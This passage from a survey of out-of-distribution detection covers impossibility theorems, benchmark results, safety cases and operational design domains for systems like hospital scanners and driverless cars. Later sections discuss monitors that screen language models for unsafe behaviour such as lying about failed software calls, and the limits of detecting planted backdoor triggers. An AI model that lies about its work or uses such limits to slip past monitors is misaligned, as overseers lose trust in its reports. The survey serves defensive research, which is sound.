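This guarantee covers wrong labels, not the detection of foreign inputs. Suppose the class contains only rules that label a scan as Alzheimer's when one measurement is below some cut-off. If this measurement is very high in a heart scan, every rule that fits the training data labels the scan "cognitively normal". The system accepts the heart scan because these rules all agree.

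In *testable learning with distribution shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), the learner makes one decision for the whole test distribution. It either returns a classifier with a low error rate on that distribution or refuses. It must not refuse if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. When some rule labels both distributions correctly, the learner can check whether any two rules that fit the training labels disagree on many test inputs. About d/ε training examples and as many test inputs are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

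That check can take too long to compute. Klivans and colleagues give efficient tests for half-spaces (half-planes in any number of dimensions) and some other classes, when the training inputs are Gaussian or consist of random bits. These tests may reject even a very small shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept moderate shifts, and efficient algorithms for abstaining on individual inputs.

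### Example outliers in training

In *outlier exposure*, the user supplies foreign examples from another source. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) trained networks to classify familiar inputs as usual, but to assign equal confidence to every category when given a foreign example. At test time, low confidence indicates a foreign input.

If the outliers are independent draws from a distribution E, telling them apart from familiar inputs is ordinary supervised learning, and the usual guarantees apply to D_in and E. For any other foreign distribution D_out, the miss rate on D_out is at most the miss rate on E plus the total variation distance between D_out and E. If no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as probable under D_out as under E, the miss rate on D_out is also at most 1/σ times the miss rate on E.

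Suppose E covers 1,000 kinds of object equally and only one of them appears in use. The total variation distance is then 0.999, so the first bound is useless. The second bound still applies, with σ = 1/1,000. To keep misses on this kind below 1%, the detector needs a miss rate below 0.001% on E. To confirm this with 99% confidence, a detector chosen in advance would have to catch about 460,000 outliers in a row, compared with 459 to confirm a miss rate below 1% on E.

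Neither bound helps with a kind of input that E does not contain. In the earlier example, familiar scans reduce to numbers between 2 and 5. If all the example outliers lie near 7, the interval from −1,000 to 6 makes no errors on either sample but still accepts every foreign scan near 0.

### Drift or contamination

Blanchard et al. and Liu et al. assume that the familiar sample is still up to date. Without this assumption, unlabelled data with 75% a and 25% b might contain no foreign inputs, because the familiar inputs could have shifted to that mix from half a and half b.

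Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculates the loss this ambiguity causes. Let t be the limit on the false alarm rate, and consider two situations. In the first, familiar inputs have not changed, but a fraction α of the stream is foreign, with the same scores as the least ordinary fraction t of familiar inputs. In the second, no input is foreign, but familiar inputs have drifted so that their scores have the same distribution as those in the first stream.

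In both cases, a fraction α + t(1 − α) of the stream has such unusual scores. If the familiar inputs have drifted, a detector that respects the limit can flag at most a fraction t of the stream. A procedure without labels behaves the same way in both situations, so when the unusual inputs include foreign ones, it catches at most

t / (α + t(1 − α))

of these.

| OOD share α | Highest detection rate with false alarms at most 10% | With false alarms at most 1% |
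|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 9% |

With labels, a detector could catch every foreign input in the first situation and still stay within the limit. More unlabelled data does not help, because the two streams have identical distributions. The bound applies to this worst case, and foreign inputs with more extreme scores can be easier to detect.

A user can still limit false alarms under drift, though not misses, by assuming a maximum share α_max of foreign inputs. If the detector flags at most a fraction t(1 − α_max) of the stream, its false alarm rate is at most t whenever the true share is at most α_max. For t = α_max = 0.1, this means flagging at most 9% of inputs, minus a margin for sampling error.

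Detectors that learn from their own decisions can make this confusion last. Balachandran tested a detector that adds the most foreign-looking part of each batch to a store of "foreign" examples. When foreign inputs arrived in bursts, many batches contained none, but the detector still added its quota from each of them. In streams with at most 10% foreign inputs, familiar inputs came to fill more than 90% of the store, and the average AUC fell by 0.163. Balachandran's remedy adds an input to the store only if a conformal test finds it unusual enough compared with a fixed sample of familiar inputs. This prevented the fall in AUC but did not raise it above its original level.

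### What the data cost before deployment

A reference sample can be easy to collect because nobody has to label it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical study with confirmed cases from one hospital and unlabelled records from the whole country. Making sure that the reference data contain every relevant kind of foreign input is harder, because it requires knowing what may arrive. Example outliers from public image collections are also easy to obtain, but their relevance to a particular hospital is equally uncertain.

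Unlabelled test data have to come from where the system will be used, so the hospital must run it for a while without relying on its answers. At 1,000 scans a day, collecting the 432,000 inputs listed in the table for α = 0.1 takes about 14 months. For α = 0.01, it would take 130 years. Methods that abstain on a given test set avoid a separate collection period, but they need the whole set before they can answer.

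Labels reduce the waiting time but require expert work. If inspecting a scan takes a minute, finding 1,060 foreign scans takes about 180 hours at α = 0.1 and 1,800 hours at α = 0.01. The hospital would then know the detector's miss rate for the foreign scans that it currently receives. If a new kind of scan starts to arrive a year later, the hospital has to collect and inspect scans again.

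## Whether real detection tasks fall within a learnable class

Detectors often do well on benchmarks, even though detection is not learnable in general. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) paired eight image classifiers with 21 detectors. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, as the familiar data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, the best pairing wrongly accepted only 0.8% of a set of plant photographs, compared with 95% for a random score.

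Good benchmark results don't contradict the theorems, because the theorems concern the worst domain in a space and a benchmark tests only a few domains. But anyone who installs a detector needs to know why it did well, since a new deployment may have none of the same advantages. Most benchmark sets may be easy, and they may contain no images chosen to defeat the detector. The networks may have learned about the "unknown" categories in pretraining, or researchers may have tuned their methods on similar outliers.

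### Near and far data on the same scale

The table shows miss rates (often called FPR@95) from Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet. EVA02-L is larger and was trained on many more images. Each entry gives the result for whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that set.

| OOD set | Usual group | ResNet-50 misses | EVA02-L misses | EVA02-L AUC |
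|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 44.9% | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 80.2% | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Without the last row, EVA02-L misses an average of 9% of far images and 25% of near ones, and ResNet-50 misses 37% and 66%. EVA02-L's average AUCs, 0.976 for far images and 0.947 for near ones, make the difference between the two look much smaller. These figures also overstate the performance a user can expect, because a user cannot pick the best of 21 detectors after seeing the foreign data.

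To build the set in the last row, Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 categories. They kept the 655 for which their annotators agreed on a specific category outside ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Each of the eight classifiers missed at least 64.4% of these images, whichever detector was used.

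These images had already misled human annotators, so they are a harder selection than most. ImageNet-O is also a hard selection, made up of foreign images chosen because ResNet-50 confidently placed them in an ImageNet category. ResNet-50 misses 69.2% of them but EVA02-L misses only 18.0%, so the worst case for one network can be fairly easy for another. Garov and Chaudhuri name ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of data with a geometric gap. If the gap exists, none of the 21 detectors could make much use of it with ResNet-50.

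### Cleaning the benchmarks

Some apparent misses are correct decisions, because many OOD sets contain in-distribution objects. For NINCO, researchers drew 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD sets and removed every image that showed an ImageNet object, which left 2,715 of the 4,400 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on the full sets and on the cleaned samples.

| OOD set | Misses in the full set | Misses after cleaning |
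|---|---|---|
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Average of all 11 sets | 22.6% | 12.2% |

Contamination therefore accounts for almost half of the average miss rate. But the removed images were not typical familiar images. The NINCO paper removed 249 of the 400 SSB-easy images. The two miss rates imply that EVA02-L accepted only about 44% of these, but 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If we count the removed images as familiar, the detector raises a false alarm on more than half of them, and the benchmark does not count these errors.

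Even careful annotators disagree about which images fall outside ImageNet's categories. The relabelling project marked 474 validation images as belonging to no ImageNet category, but when Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators checked them, they found a valid ImageNet object in 197 and could not decide about another 72.

### Rankings that depend on the foreign data

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on 15 OOD sets. With EVA02-L, each of seven detectors has the lowest miss rate on at least one set. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, also shows detector rankings that change between OOD sets. The table gives the AUCs of four detectors from that paper. "Extreme" sets look very different from the familiar data, and "synthetic" sets are artificial.

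| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.932 |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.964 |
| GEN | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.789 |
| ATS | 0.764 | 0.860 | 0.998 | 0.956 |

ATS is the worst of the four on near data and the best on extreme data. GEN does no better on extreme data than on near data, so greater distance does not always make detection easier.

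In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) also varied the training method, testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used eight OOD sets in four groups. Which group the OOD data came from explained 34% of the variation in AUC, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. Several detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the standard version of the network, which researchers usually use to develop and test new detectors. More accurate classifiers did not reliably give better detection. The average AUC rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard network and then fell slightly.

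*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) shows the same dependence across network designs. It compares 22 scores on four smaller image datasets and uses the image-text model CLIP to sort OOD sets into near, mid and far. For convolutional networks, scores based on the network's raw outputs did best on near data, and scores based on the geometry of its internal features did better on mid and far data. For vision transformers, a newer design, the best scores on mid and far data mostly measured how poorly a simplified model of the familiar features reproduced a new input's features.

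They also tried to use eight measurements of how a network's training features cluster by category to predict which detectors would suit that network. A predictor fitted on one convolutional design produced good shortlists for another. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all the detectors was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single choice. The predictor needed no OOD data for the new network, but it had learned which detectors perform best on the same OOD sets with other networks. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

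### What pretrained networks already know

Pretraining gives some networks information about the supposedly unknown categories. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, the five classifiers trained with ImageNet-21k labels miss between 18.8% and 36.5% of these images. Two networks pretrained without labels on other large collections miss 38.4% and 40.7%, and ResNet-50 misses 64.1%. The networks also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

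A pretrained network can hold the necessary information without the detector being able to use it. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with eight vision-language models, which measure the similarity between an image and a written label. Their detector compares an image x with the familiar category names and with a list of foreign names:

s(x) = F(x) / (F(x) + G(x)).

F(x) is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the familiar names, and G(x) is the same sum over the foreign names. A low s(x) means the image matches the foreign names better. The table shows average miss rates for three lists. The first contains dictionary words unlike any ImageNet category, the second contains close relatives that the language model GPT-5.4 suggested for each category, and the third contains the true names of the foreign objects.

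| OOD set | Distant words | Close relatives | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | – |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 17.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

Without foreign names, the models miss 77.8% of Fi-ImageNet-1k on average, even with the best detector for each model. The true names reduce this to 13.8% with the same models and images, so the features can separate most foreign images from familiar ones. Without the names, the detector lacks information about D_out, as in the impossibility proofs. Each practical list replaces this information with an assumption. A list of distant words works very well for plants but badly for close relatives of ImageNet categories. A list of such relatives gives better results on Fi-ImageNet-1k than the distant words do, but worse results on plants.

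### Tuning on similar outliers

Many benchmark results also rely on foreign examples to choose a detector's settings. The widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) chooses the setting with the highest AUC on a validation sample that includes OOD images, and Krumpl and colleagues tuned their detectors on such a sample too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned theirs only on familiar data. This practice of tuning on foreign examples was already a concern in 2018, when Shafaei, Schmidt and Little proposed the OD-test, which tunes a detector on one kind of outlier and tests it on others.

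How well such tuning transfers depends on how similar new outliers are to those used in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third category of foreign objects, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

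On ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out methods that train on outliers, partly because training outliers that do not overlap with the test sets are hard to find.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They measure either the network's confidence in assigning the input to a familiar category or how unusual the network's representation of the input is. Training a network only to distinguish cars from trucks does not require it to learn what makes a dog different from both.

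Their experiments show both kinds of failure:

- A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537.
- ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories make a network unsure, although they are familiar. Confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUC of only about 0.6.
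- On images of striped textures, which are foreign to ImageNet, confidence scores did about as well as chance.
- A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs made from image captions, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs.

The last result is no better than chance, but this may be harmless. The caption pairs involve the same task and the same possible answers, so a user might prefer the model to answer them.

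To find out how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUC was below 0.95 even with a very large pretrained network. A non-linear rule might separate features that a linear one cannot, so their description of the remaining error as irreducible is too strong. In a second test, they used foreign data to select the most useful directions in feature space and raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. The best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a learner without foreign data could not have chosen them.

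Krumpl and colleagues' results support part of this criticism. The network's top confidence separated correctly classified familiar images from foreign ones with an AUC of 0.907, but the AUC was only 0.677 for misclassified familiar images. This score therefore partly detects the classifier's mistakes. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUC of 0.897 in both cases. It avoids confusing foreign images with uncertain labels, but it still only measures whether an image's features are unusual.

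Li and colleagues recommend methods that aim to estimate the probability that an input is foreign. By Bayes' rule, this probability is

P(foreign | x) = α·f_out(x) / [α·f_out(x) + (1 − α)·f_in(x)].

Neither f_out nor α can be estimated from in-distribution data, so the usual detection scores rely on implicit assumptions about out-of-distribution inputs. For example, confidence works as a score if the classifier tends to assign low confidence to those inputs.

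An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. Familiar numbers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign numbers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Ranking by the true familiar density gives an AUC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, whose mean lies far below zero, ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and has an AUC of 0.921. Li and colleagues conclude that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. However, if the foreign mean were −2, the wrong model's AUC would fall to 0.079, while the true density's would stay at 0.855.

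Li and colleagues say that detection is not fundamentally difficult and that current methods are designed to answer the wrong question. Their claim is reasonable for dogs and trucks, which people can easily tell apart. But a learner can't determine from cars and trucks alone which of the many other differences between images will matter.

### Average risk instead of worst-case risk

Garov and Chaudhuri admit that their restrictions do not explain why detectors succeed in so many applications, which is one reason they suggest studying the average risk over domains.

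For a given D_in, suppose that the foreign distribution is D₁, D₂ and so on with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. A detector's average miss rate is then the same as its miss rate on the mixture

D̄ = w₁·D₁ + w₂·D₂ + …

The average-case problem is therefore detection with a single, known foreign distribution. If the learner knows the weights and α, it only has to estimate D_in, which it can do from the training sample, although the number of examples needed may still vary with D_in. The remaining difficulty is finding the right weights.

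Benchmark averages depend on these weights too. With EVA02-L and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, the miss rate is 5.8% on OpenImage-O and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. If 10% of foreign images resemble Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest resemble OpenImage-O, the average miss rate is 11.7%. If the split is even, it is 35.4%.

A low average miss rate also allows very poor results in some domains. If the average is 1%, at most 10% of domains, by weight, can have a miss rate of 10% or more. But the detector could miss every foreign input in 1% of domains, and the low average would not protect a hospital working in one of them.

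### What a benchmark can show

A benchmark can measure performance on the kinds of foreign data it contains. The 655 images in Rozumnyi and colleagues' set are enough to estimate the miss rate on similar images to within 3.9 percentage points with 95% confidence. More images of the same kind would narrow this range but provide no information about other kinds. EVA02-L's miss rate averaged 21.2% on the 14 earlier OOD sets in their comparison, but was 65.0% on the new set.

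To generalise test results to new deployments, we would need a random sample of deployments. Even if a detector worked in 15 out of 15 randomly chosen deployments, we could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 18% of all deployments. Benchmark sets are not a random sample, because researchers choose them for availability, difficulty or clean labels.

A good score also cannot show that a task belongs to a learnable class, because learnability is a property of a domain space, not of a single domain. If the supports of D_in and D_out are disjoint, the domain belongs both to the separate space, where detection is not learnable, and to the space that contains only this domain, where detection is trivially learnable. A guarantee therefore depends on whether the learner knows in advance a learnable space that contains every domain it may face.

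Even test data that include foreign images cannot confirm a gap of size τ, because closer pairs may exist outside the sample. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats look clearly different in photographs, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats nearly the same features.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is probably a real case of overlap. Its images make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, and ImageNet's makers collected the training images in much the same way. The training distribution therefore very likely produces such images too, each labeled with one of the 1,000 categories. By the theory's definition these images are ID, although they show objects outside those categories. Guarantees that require disjoint supports do not apply here. Good detection is still possible in principle, because flagging every such image would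 raise the false alarm rate by only about 1.3 percentage points.

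## What a guarantee resting on a restricted class is worth in safety work

Familiar data cannot prove that a hospital or a road belongs to a learnable domain space, yet engineers still have to argue that the systems they install there are safe. The impossibility theorems bear on such arguments as follows:

1. A claim that a system is safe needs a guarantee.
2. No learner trained only on familiar data can guarantee detection over all domains.
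3. A safety claim that relies on such a detector must therefore name the domains it covers.

The first premise requires more than safety engineers usually do. They write a *safety case*, which *Safety Cases* (2024) describes as an organised argument that deploying a system in a given setting is unlikely to do serious harm. The argument can rest on test results, design records and expert judgement, and it doesn't need a theorem. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components, and they aim for statistical guarantees.

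However, the conclusion still follows from the weaker premise that there must be some reason to expect the detector to work on kinds of input nobody has tested. Familiar data give no such reason without an assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

Some proposals for AI safety depend on detectors in this way. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) suggests that an AI agent should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a supervisor for help before it acts. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues add OOD detectors to "guard models", which screen a language model's conversations for unsafe behaviour. They tested seven kinds of failure that the training data left out, such as lying about failed software calls. Adding two detectors raised the average share of failures caught from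 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but this result does not guarantee a detection rate for any other kind of failure.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, draw this conclusion explicitly for backdoor attacks on AI models and connect it to the work of Fang and colleagues. Other authors discuss the impossibility results less. *GradPCA* (2025), which presents a new detector, includes a short proof in an appendix that any fixed detector is no better than guessing on some foreign distribution. Feng and colleagues leave the theorems out of their survey of related work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, do not cite Fang and colleagues either, but they reach the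 same rule from engineering practice, that a safety claim holds only for the operating conditions it names. The theorems also show that additional familiar data would not remove the need for this restriction.

### Operational design domains

Engineers write the restriction down as an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which a system may run, such as the type of road or the weather. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. Keeping the car in Europe avoids Chinese signs, which lie outside the detector's operational design domain and may be unfamiliar to the network. The car can still encounter rare European signs, which lie inside the domain but may also be unfamiliar to the network because its training data contained too few examples.

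Monitors check during operation whether the conditions still hold. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three things to monitor, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which studies a network that uses camera images to help land aircraft.

| What the monitor watches | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Input | Whether the image plausibly comes from the permitted conditions |
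| Output | Whether the network's answers look unusual or contradict each other |
| Internal representation of the situation | Whether the network has picked up the features on which its answer should depend |

The paper proposes a monitor of the third kind because a network can give a confident answer about a valid-looking image without having registered the relevant features.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) turns the operational design domain into a formal requirement that every input the detector accepts lie inside the conditions people have specified, so the detector must not miss any input outside them. As in the separate space, a learner that knows only its sample can be sure of meeting this requirement only by rejecting every input outside that sample.

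An operational design domain is also a weaker restriction than a domain space in the mathematical sense, because it limits where and when a system runs rather than which foreign inputs can turn up there. Restricting a car to motorways in daylight, for example, doesn't limit what may fall off a lorry. Such a restriction supports a guarantee only to the extent that it makes some foreign inputs impossible, or so rare that missing them hardly matters.

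Some conditions are easy to check because the monitor does not have to learn them from images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) considers a component that may be used only in Germany. Suppose that half of all use outside the permitted conditions happens abroad, and that checking the vehicle's position catches 99% of those cases. The check then catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all use outside the conditions. If such use makes up 1% of driving, the undetected part falls to about 0.5% of driving. The paper finds no way to justify a similar figure for a learned detector. Engineers can measure its false alarm rate, but they have no representative sample of the inputs it should catch.

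In November 2026, California narrowed the conditions in which Waymo's driverless taxis may drive. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and barred the cars from freeways starting 11 November. The bar covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the closure. It then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar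 Prieto, 2026).

The department was responding to incidents rather than applying learning theory, but it picked a condition that is easy to enforce. A car can tell from a map whether it is on a freeway, while the cars had already failed to respond correctly to construction closures. The ban keeps them away from freeway closures, but it also rules out every ordinary freeway trip and does nothing about construction work on city streets.

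### Hidden backdoors

Similar limits apply to finding faults in AI models. An attacker can plant a *backdoor* by altering some training examples, so that the model misbehaves whenever a secret trigger appears. For example, a network might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a certain sticker on it.

Pichler and colleagues study detectors that classify a training set of N examples as clean or poisoned. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀, and an attacker may have replaced a share of them with draws from another distribution, P_b. The detector can use the whole training set and the exact distribution P₀. They also assume that P₀ and P_b are nearly disjoint, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for some small β. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above zero, no detector can guarantee an error probability below 1/2, the same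 as a coin toss.

The difficulty is the same as in goodness-of-fit testing with too many categories. If P₀ is uniform on K possible examples and P_b is uniform on an unknown fraction β of them, even a training set the attacker has replaced entirely looks clean unless some examples repeat, and repeats are unlikely until N is around √(βK). With infinitely many possible examples, K can be arbitrarily large.

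For finite K, Pichler and colleagues prove a lower bound on N that grows at the same rate. With β = 0.001 and an error probability of 10%, the bound is about 60 examples for a small table of flower measurements, 3 billion for a table of census records and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 images. The result changes if β is zero and the possible examples are countable, because a single example outside the support of P₀ then reveals the attack.

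Pichler and colleagues also prove an exact link between backdoor detection and OOD detection. They treat a whole training set as one input, which is familiar if it is clean and foreign if the attacker has altered it. OOD detection is then PAC learnable over a family of attacks if and only if a detector with enough extra clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b. They conclude that a backdoor detector needs specific assumptions about the data or the attack, and they call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility". They add that most published defences are tested only on models with backdoors, so their false alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

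Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, show that one restriction on the attacker can make backdoors detectable. In their game, the attacker must choose a function f before the trigger is picked at random. The attacker must then produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing f, the original and altered functions could be interchangeable, and no defence would do better than guessing.

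With a random trigger, the defender's best guaranteed probability of success is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus an amount proportional to d·ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The defender uses the function's outputs on a few random inputs to predict its output on the suspicious one, repeats this with fresh random inputs, and rejects the suspicious input if most predictions disagree with the actual output. Unlike in OOD detection, a finite VC dimension helps here, because the altered function still matches the original almost everywhere and so provides labels of both kinds. However, the defence can take too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

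### Hallucinations

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a fluent but false statement. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) represent the true statements by an unknown set K from a known list of candidate sets, and the statements that the model can produce by a set G. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether G contains anything false, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

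Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed if and only if a learner could eventually identify K from true statements alone, which is possible for very few lists of candidate sets. The difficulty arises even in a simple case where the model can produce every statement, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are true for some unknown n.

1. Show the detector the statements in order. It must eventually declare the model truthful, because every statement may be true.
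2. When it does, stop at the current statement, n, and repeat it. The detector must eventually change its answer, because only the first n statements may be true.
3. Continue with statement n + 1 and go back to step 1.

The detector changes its answer for ever, although the sequence contains every statement and the right answer is "truthful". (The printed example, in which K contains all multiples of an unknown number, does not show this. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the unknown number, so a detector can succeed.)

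Labelled errors make hallucination detection possible for every countable list of candidate sets. If each statement is labelled "true" or "false", the detector can declare that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds a false statement that the model would produce. In the example, the label on statement n + 1 is enough, much as a single foreign example can be enough in OOD detection.

The positive result is weak as a safety guarantee. It sets no limit on how many labels a detector may need, and a detector that has found no error cannot determine whether it has received enough. The result also requires every false statement to eventually appear with its label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough.

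### Assumptions that training data cannot confirm

An obvious objection to conditional guarantees is that familiar data cannot verify the condition they depend on. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an extreme case. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding after deployment, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe and E holds, or if it is dangerous and E does not hold. Training an AI system on safe responses also trains it on saferous ones, and more examples collected while E holds cannot distinguish the two. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a more practical case in its study of when models for tabular data become unreliable. It calls its only assumption about shifted data the most delicate of its assumptions, because nobody can check it directly without labelled OOD examples.

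However, people can sometimes make an assumption true instead of inferring it from data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls for assumptions that are "testable, plausible, or enforced by data collection". For example, a hospital can send the detector only brain scans from one type of scanner. This keeps out heart scans as long as staff follow the procedure, whereas no amount of training on brain scans could guarantee that. Brain scans with unusual lesions would still reach the detector, so the hospital still needs an assumption about those.

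Enforcement works less well against an adversary, who looks for inputs that violate the assumption. An attacker who can place an input closer than τ to a familiar one defeats a detector that relies on a gap of size τ. Past data do not help, because they show what attackers did before they knew the defence. Pichler and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the detector and can adapt to it. A restriction then has to follow from something the attacker cannot do, such as choosing the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game.

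New situations can make an assumption false even without an attacker. Hodge and colleagues recommend updating the operational design domain and the safety case when monitoring reveals a shift. This limits how long the system operates under a false assumption, but only if someone notices the shift. A detector that misses a new kind of input raises no alarm, so the first sign of the shift may be an accident.

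### Whether restriction only moves the risk

Restricting a claim does not by itself make the world safer, because the excluded situations still occur. Suppose that the probability of harm on a trip is at most h while the system stays within its stated conditions, and that it leaves them on a fraction q of trips. Let m be the fraction of these departures that the monitor misses, and f the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. If we count every missed departure as harmful, then

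P(harm) ≤ h + q·(m + (1 − m)·f).

Suppose h is one in a million and q is 1%. If the position check is the only monitor, m is 50.5%. With f at 10%, the second term is about 0.55%, more than 5,000 times h. A better guarantee within the stated conditions would hardly change the total.

The fallback is not always available either. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception while the images are out of distribution. In the hospital, a radiologist can read the scans that the detector holds back, but this takes time.

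The objection is correct that restriction moves risk, but the risk can move to where people can measure and reduce it. An operator can estimate q from logs if location or road type defines the conditions, and can lower q by changing the rules. People can also test a fallback deliberately. For a learned detector with no foreign examples, m remains unknown, so a safety case should rely on that detector as little as possible.

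### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would not make a system safe. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors whether or not the input is OOD, which they call *out-of-model-scope* detection. They simulated a detector that flags every OOD image and no others, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. When the OOD images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of the tests, because the network also mislabels in-distribution images.

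An OOD detector can miss a much larger share of errors when foreign inputs are rare. One of their networks labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. If it is wrong on every foreign image, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all its errors when half of the inputs are foreign, 64% when a tenth are, and only 14% when one in a hundred is.

An OOD detector can also discard correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the images, the network still labelled 80.4% of them correctly, so a detector that flagged them all would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. Hodge and colleagues mention a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should still work under a black ceiling, even though the images are unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin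 and Dutta, 2025) therefore describes a system that monitors safety directly. It predicts the paths of race cars and raises an alarm if a predicted path leads to a collision.
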